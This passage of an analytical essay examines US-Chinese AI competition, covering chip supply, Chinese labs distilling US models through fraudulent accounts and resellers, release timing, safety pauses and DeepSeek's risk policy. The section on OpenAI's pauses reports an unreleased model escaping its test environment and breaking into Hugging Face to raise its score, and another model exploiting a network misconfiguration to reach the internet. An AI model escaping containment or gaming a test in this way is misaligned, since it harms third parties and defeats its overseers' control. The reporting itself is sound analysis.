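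Huawei can't replace that supply soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% of Nvidia's compute output in 2026. Even if Huawei doubled its output every year and Nvidia's stayed flat, Huawei would need more than four and a half years to match Nvidia. Its Ascend 950 has about half the performance of an H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. However, a study by the bank MUFG, cited by Tom's Hardware, puts the older Ascend 910C close to the H100 in raw computing power. But the number of chips matters more than their quality, and HBM is the main limit on how many Huawei can make.

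Huawei is growing quickly all the same. Its AI chip revenue may rise by at least 60% in 2026, to about $12 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. In September it brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Its Ascend data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

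### What distillation can transfer

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for the next word. If the teacher gives "bank" a 70% chance, "shore" 20% and "river" 10%, the student learns from all three numbers. A company that uses a rival's API usually sees only the word the teacher chose, so it has to train on the text alone.

This works well when the developer has no training material of its own for a skill. Lambert adds that it is harder than it sounds, because training on a strong teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

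Distillation can't replace reinforcement learning. In the version that DeepSeek published in 2024, the model answers each question several times and gets a reward for each answer, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one answer in four is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. The answers have to come from the model being trained, because training aims to change how likely that model is to give them.

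But distillation can bring a model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts and tries each question 16 times. It gets at least one right answer on only 1 − 0.999^16 ≈ 1.6% of the questions. If distilled examples first raise its success rate to once in 20 attempts, it gets at least one right answer on 56% of them. Without those examples, the developer would need about 820 attempts per question to do as well, or roughly 50 times the compute. In this invented example, a developer with enough chips could get the same result without distillation, so distillation is most valuable to a developer that is short of chips.

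Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, makes a similar argument from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils. Beren thinks losing access to US models would not slow Chinese developers much, because the difficult part of reinforcement learning is building varied tasks and graders that the model can't fool. DeepSeek's R1 paper also showed that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples, though less efficiently. That experiment doesn't prove complete independence from US models, because the underlying model had learned from a huge amount of text, some of which US models may have written.

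Distillers can also use models to grade answers and write training tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and that a distiller can use a model to write tens of thousands of new tasks.

### How much distillation goes on

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of a larger six-week campaign. The table applies Lambert's guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange to all four cases.

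| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |

For comparison, Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of data. MiniMax and Alibaba therefore collected enough to matter, but Lambert considers DeepSeek's amount negligible. All four amounts are well below the "few trillion" tokens that ByteDance's Zhu mentioned, but Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detected.

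Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because extraction at scale requires advanced chips. This is only partly right, because distillation itself needs relatively few chips, while the reinforcement learning that follows needs many more. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 71 billion active parameters, like Qwen4-Max, would need about 1.7 × 10^23 calculations to learn from 400 billion tokens. A thousand H100s could do that in about five days at 40% of their maximum speed.

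In September 2026 three US security agencies made the strongest accusation so far. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. The agencies think it likely that Beijing knew. According to the advisory, the companies reached Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through cloud providers and "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from. MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own programming, so it relied on a US model for more than training.

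The advisory is better evidence that distillation happened than of how much it helped, because it does not compare models trained with and without distilled data. Its dates are also odd. At least eight of the twelve models it lists as sources for R1 and V3 came out after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the advisory's "mid-2025" end date for the campaign. The advisory also states that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had been public for only five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, and export controls made it unavailable for part of that time, so its answers can only have influenced the last stage of K3's training.

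### How much it explains

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US officials warned that some distillation by Chinese companies could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials didn't deny that their companies distil, and defended it as a standard technique. They were open to acting against theft but promised nothing specific. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for training a Qwen model. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

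Reuters' sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and neither offered a measurement. Anthropic can't measure the effect precisely either, although its representative told Fox News that the gains were "substantial" (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). In April the White House took a more modest position than the September advisory, saying that distillers can't replicate the full capabilities of US models (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

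If effective compute grows tenfold each year, a developer three months behind the leader has 10^(−3/12), or 56%, of the leader's effective compute. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro corresponds to 22%. But Liang puts DeepSeek's share of compute at a twentieth, or 5%. If other Chinese developers are similarly placed, they have roughly four to eleven times the effective compute that their chips alone would predict. Distillation may explain part of this difference, but so may rented chips, efficient designs, published research, tuning to tests and US developers' habit of delaying the release of their best models. With so many other possible causes, the evidence doesn't support calling distillation "the main reason".

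Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* gives a more specific explanation, based on visits to most of the leading Chinese developers. China has no equivalent of the US companies that pay engineers and consultants to write training data, so start-ups distil to fill the gap, while companies like Alibaba and ByteDance can use data from their other businesses. On this account, losing access to US models would be a temporary setback, since paying experts to write data is much easier than making advanced chips. ByteDance's decision not to distil fits this explanation. But Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling in the same month the essay appeared, and if the accusation is true, a large company with plenty of its own data also found distillation worthwhile.

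### Ideas that started in China

DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning is probably the best-known Chinese contribution. Earlier versions needed a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer was going. DeepSeek replaced that model with the average score of a group of answers, which saves memory and compute, and US researchers have widely adopted the method. Moonshot published a way to keep very large training runs stable with Muon, a training algorithm that American researchers had developed. Ideas travel in both directions, but nobody can measure how much because closed US developers rarely say which techniques they use.

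Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers have also built products on Chinese open models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, a Western model whose developers learned from Kimi. This was legal because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the same use of GPT or Claude.

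Chinese developers also learn from each other. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), says that some started building large models only after DeepSeek's success and came close to the best open models in about six months. Beren notes that they distil each other's models. If the US cut off access to its models completely, Chinese developers could still distil weaker domestic ones.

The evidence on chips is more mixed. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips, so large-scale training without Nvidia is possible. However, Chinese companies still try hard to get Nvidia chips, including by smuggling, which suggests that training on domestic chips remains slower or more troublesome.

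### Would a US pause let China overtake?

Opponents of a pause in training argue that if US developers stopped, Chinese developers would catch up and then pull ahead. If US developers only delayed releases, they would continue their research, but Chinese developers could not distill the newest US models. The gap between the best US and Chinese models, including unreleased ones, would then probably grow.

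The argument applies only if the US pauses and Chinese developers do not. Their founders' statements about AGI suggest that they are unlikely to pause voluntarily. Beijing appears less interested in AGI than the founders are and could order a pause, but nobody knows whether it would.

Chinese developers would then very probably catch up. They would know that the US level was achievable, and they could keep learning from the US models already on sale. The time they needed would depend on the size of the US lead and how much of their current pace they kept. The table shows how many months this would take.

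| US lead when the pause begins | Same pace | Half the pace | A quarter of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 6.5 months | 6.5 | 13 | 26 |
| 15 months | 15 | 30 | 60 |

The top row uses the current public lag of about three months. The middle row adds the three and a half months that Anthropic's staff may have had a model at Fable 5's level before the public did. The bottom row uses the middle of Liang's range. A six-month pause would end the US lead only in the most pessimistic part of the table, while a two-year pause would end it in most cases.

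Dependence on the US matters most when Chinese developers try to overtake it. Overtaking is harder than catching up because they would have no stronger model to distil and no leader to show them which ideas work. On the assumptions of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a company with a twentieth of the leader's compute has 22% of its research capacity, so progress beyond the US level might be four or five times slower than US progress had been. The slowdown would be smaller if Chinese developers kept publishing their methods, because each would benefit from the others' experiments. It might also be smaller if models at the US level are good enough to help with AI research. Even so, if Chinese progress depends heavily on US models, a US pause would let China draw level but not get far ahead.

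A lost lead would also have to be hard to win back. US companies would still own most of the world's chips during a pause, and could study whatever Chinese developers published. After restarting, they could probably regain the lead with one or two large training runs, unless a Chinese company had reached the point where AI improves itself faster than a rival can follow. Cloud providers would look for new customers for the unused chips, but the November rule would let Washington stop them from renting large numbers to Chinese companies.

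The argument is therefore weak against a pause of a few months and much stronger against an open-ended one. It depends more on the length of the pause and on access to chips than on whether Chinese developers can do original research, which they plainly can.

### What would settle the question

In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Uren, the controls in effect stopped everyone from using the two models. The government lifted them on 30 June, and Moonshot announced K3 sixteen days later. K3's success is weak evidence of how Moonshot would do without access to such models, because the controls lasted less than three weeks and K3 must have been nearly finished.

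We would learn more from a longer interruption, especially if researchers compared the six companies in the advisory with ByteDance. If the six rely mainly on distillation, their lag should grow over the next two or three releases while ByteDance's stays about the same. The effect should appear first in coding and tool use, which the distillers targeted most. The distillers react quickly to what is available. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. But banning only Chinese customers might not really interrupt access. Resellers offer Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price, partly by sharing subscriptions and selling records of users' conversations, and Uren expects them to survive anything short of a ban on everyone.

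A US developer could test more cleanly whether Chinese progress depends on US models by announcing a model, publishing its benchmark scores and withholding it for a year. If a Chinese model matched those scores after the usual lag, access to the US model would not have been necessary. If Chinese models stalled near the level of the best public US model, the most likely explanation would be that they depend on access to US models. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April was close to such a test, but Fable 5, a public model of about the same level, came out two months later.

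The November rule will test how much rented chips matter, if officials enforce it. Companies that lose rented compute will probably prioritize research when allocating what remains, so users should see higher prices and tighter usage limits before they see weaker models. A wider lag behind US models might not be visible until the second half of 2027.

The clearest sign of independence would be a Chinese model that could do something no available US model could. There are already narrow examples, such as K3.1 Pro scoring two points higher than Daybreak Blue on the Artificial Analysis hacking test. A distilled model could still achieve such results, since a student model can surpass its teacher. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet from Opus so well. A Chinese lead that spanned a wide range of private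 tests and lasted through several US releases would be much harder to explain by copying.

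## How competition has affected the timing of releases

Developers that learn from each other's models may also push each other to release sooner. The best-documented case is OpenAI's reaction to Google in December 2025. There is much less evidence that Chinese and American developers have changed each other's release dates. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training, although a strong Chinese model had just come out.

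### Signs that a rival set the date

A developer can always spend another week training and testing a model, and it stops when the benefit of one more week falls below the cost of waiting. Suppose the benefit starts at $40 million a week and halves every two weeks, while waiting costs $10 million a week in lost sales. The developer should launch after four weeks. If a rival's launch raises the cost of waiting to $20 million a week, it should launch after two. The developer could honestly call the model ready on either date, so even if it says it waited until the model was ready, pressure from a rival may still have hastened the launch.

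Launches that fall close together are the easiest sign to find, but they prove little. Suppose eight developers each launch an important model every 90 days on average, on dates that have nothing to do with one another. The chance that at least one of the other seven launches within a week before or after any given launch is

1 − e^(−7 × 14/90) ≈ 0.66.

Two-thirds of launches would then seem clustered even if no developer was reacting to another. Moonshot released k1.5 and DeepSeek released R1 on the same day in January 2025, and coincidence is enough to explain that.

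Shortened testing would be better evidence that competition affected a release date, but outsiders would need to know how long the developer normally tests and whether it had found a faster way to do the same work. A change of plan is more useful evidence, especially if it puts the company at a disadvantage. Testimony from inside a company is the most direct evidence of motive, but it usually reaches the public through leaks, and a chief executive who wants staff to work harder has a reason to exaggerate the threat from competitors.

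### OpenAI's "code red" and the response to Kimi K3

On 1 December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red" and told staff it was a critical time for ChatGPT. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, he was partly responding to competition from companies such as Google, whose new Gemini 3 compared well with OpenAI's available models. Altman postponed work on advertising and agents. OpenAI reportedly planned to release a new reasoning model as early as the following week, and it released GPT-5.2 that month.

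OpenAI put off a new source of income to improve its main product, which is good evidence that a rival changed its priorities. The effect on the release date is less clear. A model due within days must have been nearly finished, so Gemini 3 can have brought it forward by a few weeks at most. Transformer also mentions a newly pretrained model, code-named Garlic, that was already in development and that OpenAI expected to release early in 2026. Transformer's account doesn't show that OpenAI tested either model for less time than usual.

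The rival in this case was American. DeepSeek released V3.2 on the same Monday and claimed that it performed as well as GPT-5, but the release came too late to have had much influence on Altman's decision.

Of the Chinese launches, Kimi K3 is the most likely to have changed US release dates, given the rush of American products that Taboga describes. But Axios reported when K3 launched that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so the release of Opus 5 by early September doesn't show that K3 sped it up. An analyst quoted in the same article expected K3 to trigger "some code red" at US companies, but this was a prediction rather than a report from inside one.

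That prediction fits poorly with OpenAI's announcement on 7 August, 22 days after K3's launch, that it was slowing work on Astra, its most important product and the model most likely to restore its lead. K3 may still have affected prices or the release dates of smaller products.

### DeepSeek's preview and Moonshot's weights

Chinese developers often release a model in two steps. DeepSeek offers a preview or experimental version first, and Moonshot sells access before it publishes the weights. The table shows how long the second step took.

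| Model | First step | Second step | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Experimental version, 29 September 2025 | Full release, 1 December 2025 | 63 days |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Preview, 24 April 2026 | General release of V4-Pro, 13 August 2026 | 111 days |
| Kimi K3 | Launch, 16 July 2026 | Weights, planned for 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Launch, 23 October 2026 | Weights, 4 November 2026 | 12 days |

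DeepSeek's release log shows 144 days without a new model before V4's preview, then another long wait before the general release. These are the company's two longest gaps since it released V2.5 in September 2024, and the log gives no reason for the second. The general release came four weeks after a domestic rival launched K3, so DeepSeek may have been hurrying to respond, or it may simply have finished the work. If rivals were pressing DeepSeek to launch, something else was holding it back, most obviously its shortage of chips.

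The preview may reveal more about competition than the general release does. It let DeepSeek attract users and publicity in April with a model it did not yet consider finished. The date also suited its fundraising, since Liang met investors in May and the company closed its first outside round in June. This evidence is circumstantial, but fundraising is at least as plausible an explanation for the date as K3, which was not public until July.

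Releasing a model as a preview shouldn't be counted as restraint either. Outsiders, including the US government's testing centre, could already use V4 Pro in the spring, so any risks it posed had begun by then.

Moonshot's delays before releasing weights are so similar, and it announced them so clearly in advance, that they look like company routine. Axios gave 27 July as the planned date for K3's weights, and they came out that month. The obvious benefit of waiting is a short period in which nobody else can host the model and undercut Moonshot's price. At June's revenue rate of about $300 million a year, 12 days would bring in about $10 million. That figure is probably too low for the days after a successful launch, but it suggests that Moonshot gives up little revenue by publishing early.

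The interval could also improve safety, because thousands of people use the model while Moonshot can still withdraw it, and Moonshot could stop the release of the weights if they find a serious problem. But Moonshot promised a date for that release before it knew what those users would find. Missing a publicly promised date is embarrassing for a developer, and customers may already have made plans around it.

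### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The clearest schedule changes in 2026 were delays, which both companies attributed to safety. In July an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the isolated environment where staff were testing its hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Researchers took about a week to discover this, according to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the model was trying to get a higher score on the test, and that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training.

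OpenAI then announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the critical level of hacking ability in its safety policy, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). It stopped any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as the reasons for a wider slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy next, and its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026).

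An internal research model exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network configuration and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, according to 金融界's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the second pause in three months. OpenAI described the halt on 18 November, which is sometimes given as the date of the halt itself, in a longer document on its safeguards that EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises.

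Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as explaining that the company wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably it does what its developers intend) and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

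### What the pauses cost

Some observers doubt that these were real sacrifices. 财联社, a Chinese financial news agency, called OpenAI's August announcement the latest American fashion for showing off how powerful one's models are. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that some internet users suspect developers could blame safety for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a developer had paused for safety or because the run was failing.

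The marketing explanation doesn't fit OpenAI's case very well. A company can advertise a powerful model without admitting that the model attacked another company and that staff didn't notice for a week. OpenAI also slowed down at a bad time. According to 刘, its revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter to $6.7 billion, which disappointed investors because Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, and OpenAI's operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. The new monitoring also added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

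Still, the delay to products was either short or is yet to come. Altman said in August that OpenAI would release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Astra was on sale by 23 October, eleven weeks after OpenAI announced it was slowing the model down.

The main doubt about Anthropic's delay is whether it would have happened anyway. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would now be spending its compute on the next stage in any case. Independent evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic could probably check this if the company lets them see its training schedule. Amodei disclosed the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which counts in the company's favour because new shareholders don't want to hear that a product will be late.

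Even a genuine six-week delay to pretraining at Anthropic may have little effect on how soon dangerous abilities arrive, although it may postpone the company's next model by several weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that such a delay would push those abilities back by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because research would hardly slow. Anthropic's staff could keep improving reinforcement learning and running experiments, then use what they learned once pretraining starts.

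### Models kept inside the company

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that both companies have models far more powerful than anything on sale and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Staff disagree about whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones.

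This testimony comes from insiders, but they are anonymous, and some of them want the companies to slow down. Neither company contradicted the main claim in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Anthropic's point is a reason to be cautious about using release dates to measure competition. A company that withholds its best model from customers can still use it to write code and design experiments for the next one. If several developers did this, launches would become less frequent while capabilities continued to grow, and outsiders would mistake a faster race for a slower one. The employees who spoke to Mills instead feared that executives would choose profits and release the models anyway.

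### Would outsiders know about a Chinese pause?

A Chinese developer could have stopped a training run this year without telling anyone. The public learned that OpenAI had halted training in September, and later that the halt had ended, only because OpenAI announced it, and Chinese developers publish less about their safety work. Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the documentation for DeepSeek-V3.2, but noted that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept the results private. Zhipu did announce a safety assessment for GLM-5.4, but the assessment held back only API access, not the launch to subscribers.

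Chinese developers may also have had less reason to pause. OpenAI acted after its models had broken into another company's systems and got past OpenAI's own network restrictions. Open-weight models have been six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, which suggests a Chinese developer would face a comparable incident in early 2027. It could come later, because the OpenAI model was unreleased and probably ahead of the public ones, or sooner, because K3.1 Pro did very well on one hacking test in October.

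If Chinese developers announced fewer pauses than US developers, that would be poor evidence that they show less restraint, because weaker models and less disclosure could each explain the difference. There is independent evidence for both. To show that Chinese developers are less willing to stop, we would need a case in which one of them had a serious incident and continued anyway.

Under the policy DeepSeek published on 3 December, an ethics committee must approve the release of weights for its most capable models, and the company can postpone a release while it fixes a problem (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The policy appeared three days after Amodei's essay, too soon to have been written in response, but months of public pauses in the US may have made it easier for DeepSeek's managers to accept pauses of their own.

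### Rivals at home and rivals abroad

Most of the evidence of pressure on US developers' release dates concerns competition with other US developers. Google prompted OpenAI's code red, and OpenAI's investors were comparing it with Anthropic. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put the lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If "a few months" means three, the delay is almost half of a typical lead over a US rival and roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over a Chinese one.

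Those percentages depend on Amodei's estimate of the Chinese lag, which is longer than the public record suggests. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best US model at the start of December, and with a lead of that size, the delay would set the company back as much against China as against OpenAI. But a company acts on what its managers believe, and they can also see their own unreleased models, which the public data leave out.

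The US pauses also partly offset each other. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for at least two weeks in August and 11 days in September, or at least 25 days in all. Anthropic is giving up at least 42 days. On this crude count, Anthropic loses about 17 days relative to OpenAI, while a Chinese developer that kept going would gain the full 42 on Anthropic. A company worried mainly about China would therefore have seen the delay as a bigger setback than one worried mainly about its US rivals. Both companies slowed down anyway, which suggests that fear of China did not determine their decisions about a delay of a few weeks.

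Foreign and domestic rivals seem to affect different decisions at Chinese developers. OpenAI's launch of o1 influenced what Moonshot built, and DeepSeek's launch of R1 influenced how Moonshot competed for users, but one company's experience is too little to establish a general rule. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek has said that a Chinese or American rival led it to change a release date.

China has much more influence on how long US developers are willing to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he hoped that slowing down could give developers an extra year or two for safety work without the US losing its lead. That is at least as long as his highest current estimate of the US lead, so a slowdown of that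 length would probably require Chinese developers to slow down too. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and he would pause research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the US was serious about negotiating.

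## How developers test models and decide what to release

A slowdown makes AI safer only if developers use the time to identify dangerous models and then hold them back. US developers have published rules for doing this since 2023. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of an internal policy. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) calls the policy China's first frontier risk policy written specifically for open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google base their rules mainly on what a model can do. DeepSeek first compares a model with its rivals' models, so other companies' releases affect how closely it examines its own.

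The summary was online only briefly. On 4 December Guancha, a Shanghai news site, found that it had disappeared from DeepSeek's transparency centre and relied on copies that readers had saved. A company may take a document down to correct it, so the removal doesn't show that DeepSeek has dropped the policy. But while the summary is missing, nobody outside the company can point to an official text if DeepSeek breaks the rules.

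### What DeepSeek has promised

DeepSeek's policy covers four areas of risk. The first is large-scale cyberattacks. The second is making chemical or biological weapons easier to design, obtain or release. The third is harmful manipulation, which means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people whose decisions are very important. The fourth is loss of control, which means that humans can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists almost the same areas, but also includes radiological and nuclear weapons.

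DeepSeek's list of loss-of-control risks includes a model that creates or improves other AI systems on its own, according to Beijing News. Liang sees such a model as a step towards AGI, so DeepSeek hopes to build one even though it has promised to control the risk.

In each area, DeepSeek tests what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to. The absence of that tendency is less reassuring in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can train it to behave differently.

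Safeguards also depend on how people access the model. DeepSeek can filter requests and answers on its own website and API, but the filters run on its servers and don't come with the weights. It therefore approves hosted services and weights separately, and may approve a model for the API but not for download. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek has to test the model in all four areas with the filters off.

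DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier in each area, using two points of comparison. One is the strongest model that anyone can download, and the other is the leading group of models that companies offer only through controlled access. If c is the candidate's ability in one area, o that of the best open model and f that of the best closed models, the tiers are:

- L1: c < o
- L2: o ≤ c < f
- L3: c ≥ f

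DeepSeek can publish the weights of an L1 model after a routine assessment. An L2 model needs a red-line analysis, which compares its risks with limits that don't depend on what rivals have released. DeepSeek must also meet three conditions, according to the technology site Zhidongxi. It must apply its safeguards strictly and prefer those that still work after release. It must complete the tests without filters and consider a staged release. Its ethics committee must explicitly approve the release. For an L3 model, the red-line analysis must also show that the remaining risk is well below the red line, and DeepSeek must record this safety margin internally.

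The tiers apply separately to each area, so a model with a modest overall ranking can still be L3 in one area. In this invented example, the candidate is weaker than the best open model in two areas.

| Risk area | Best open model | Best closed model | Candidate | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemistry and biology | 55 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
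| Loss of control | 50 | 65 | 45 | L1 |

DeepSeek could not publish this model's weights without showing a safety margin for manipulation, even though the model would count as ordinary in biology. It could still offer the model through its API if its filters reduced the risk enough.

The size of the margin is the least certain part of the policy. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews, and hasn't committed to publishing its full margin analyses. Suppose the red line for hacking corresponds to a score of 90 and a model scores 82, give or take 5. Its true level could be as high as 87, which is still below the line. But if users could add 6 points with better tools or further training, the model would reach 93. DeepSeek could then tighten the filters on its own service, but it can't change weights that people have already downloaded.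 A sensible margin for open weights therefore has to allow for improvements other people make after release.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技. DeepSeek also promises to keep assessing models during training and after major updates, and to protect unreleased weights from theft.

The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, models, products and operations. It can also invite outside experts. If each of the seven areas sent one person, safety staff would have one seat in seven. DeepSeek says that the teams that test models are strictly independent of those that manage releases, which should make it harder for a product manager to influence test results. But all the permanent members work for the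 company, which has an interest in releasing the model.

### What happens when rivals release stronger models

A model's tier can change without any change to the model. In the table, the candidate with a hacking score of 70 starts as L2 because the best open model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 80. Once a rival publishes an open model that scores 75, the candidate becomes L1. The last column shows how the same events affect a stronger model's tier.

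| Event | Best open model | Best closed model | Model scoring 70 | Model scoring 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 60 | 80 | L2 | L3 |
| A rival publishes an open model | 75 | 80 | L1 | L3 |
| A US company launches a closed model | 75 | 90 | L1 | L2 |
| Another rival publishes an open model | 85 | 90 | L1 | L1 |

The model at 82 moves from the strictest tier to the loosest, although it can do as much damage as before. The move could take only months. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, a model that matches today's best closed model will be L1 in about half a year, and DeepSeek could then publish it after a routine assessment. For a model near the frontier, the tiers would then mainly delay release by about as long as the gap between open and closed models.

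There is a reasonable argument for this. If attackers can already download a model that scores 75, releasing another that scores 70 adds little risk. Withholding the second model would deprive legitimate users of it and protect almost nobody. Defenders have also had time to prepare for attacks at that level.

But marginal risk also depends on how much a model costs to use. Suppose the stronger model costs an attacker $10 per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time, while the weaker one costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time. With $1,000, the attacker can expect two successful attacks from the stronger model and ten from the weaker one. A cheap L1 model could therefore do more harm than the expensive model whose greater ability put it in L1. DeepSeek's assessments are supposed to record both a model's marginal contribution to a risk and its cumulative contribution. If the company takes these records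 seriously, it could use them to catch a case that the tiers miss.

The red-line analysis limits the loosening further. DeepSeek takes its red lines from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. According to Guancha, the framework has five red lines across the four risk areas and defines risk by where people use the model, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do. DeepSeek can't control who uses an open-weight model or where they use it, so the main thing it can limit is the model's abilities.

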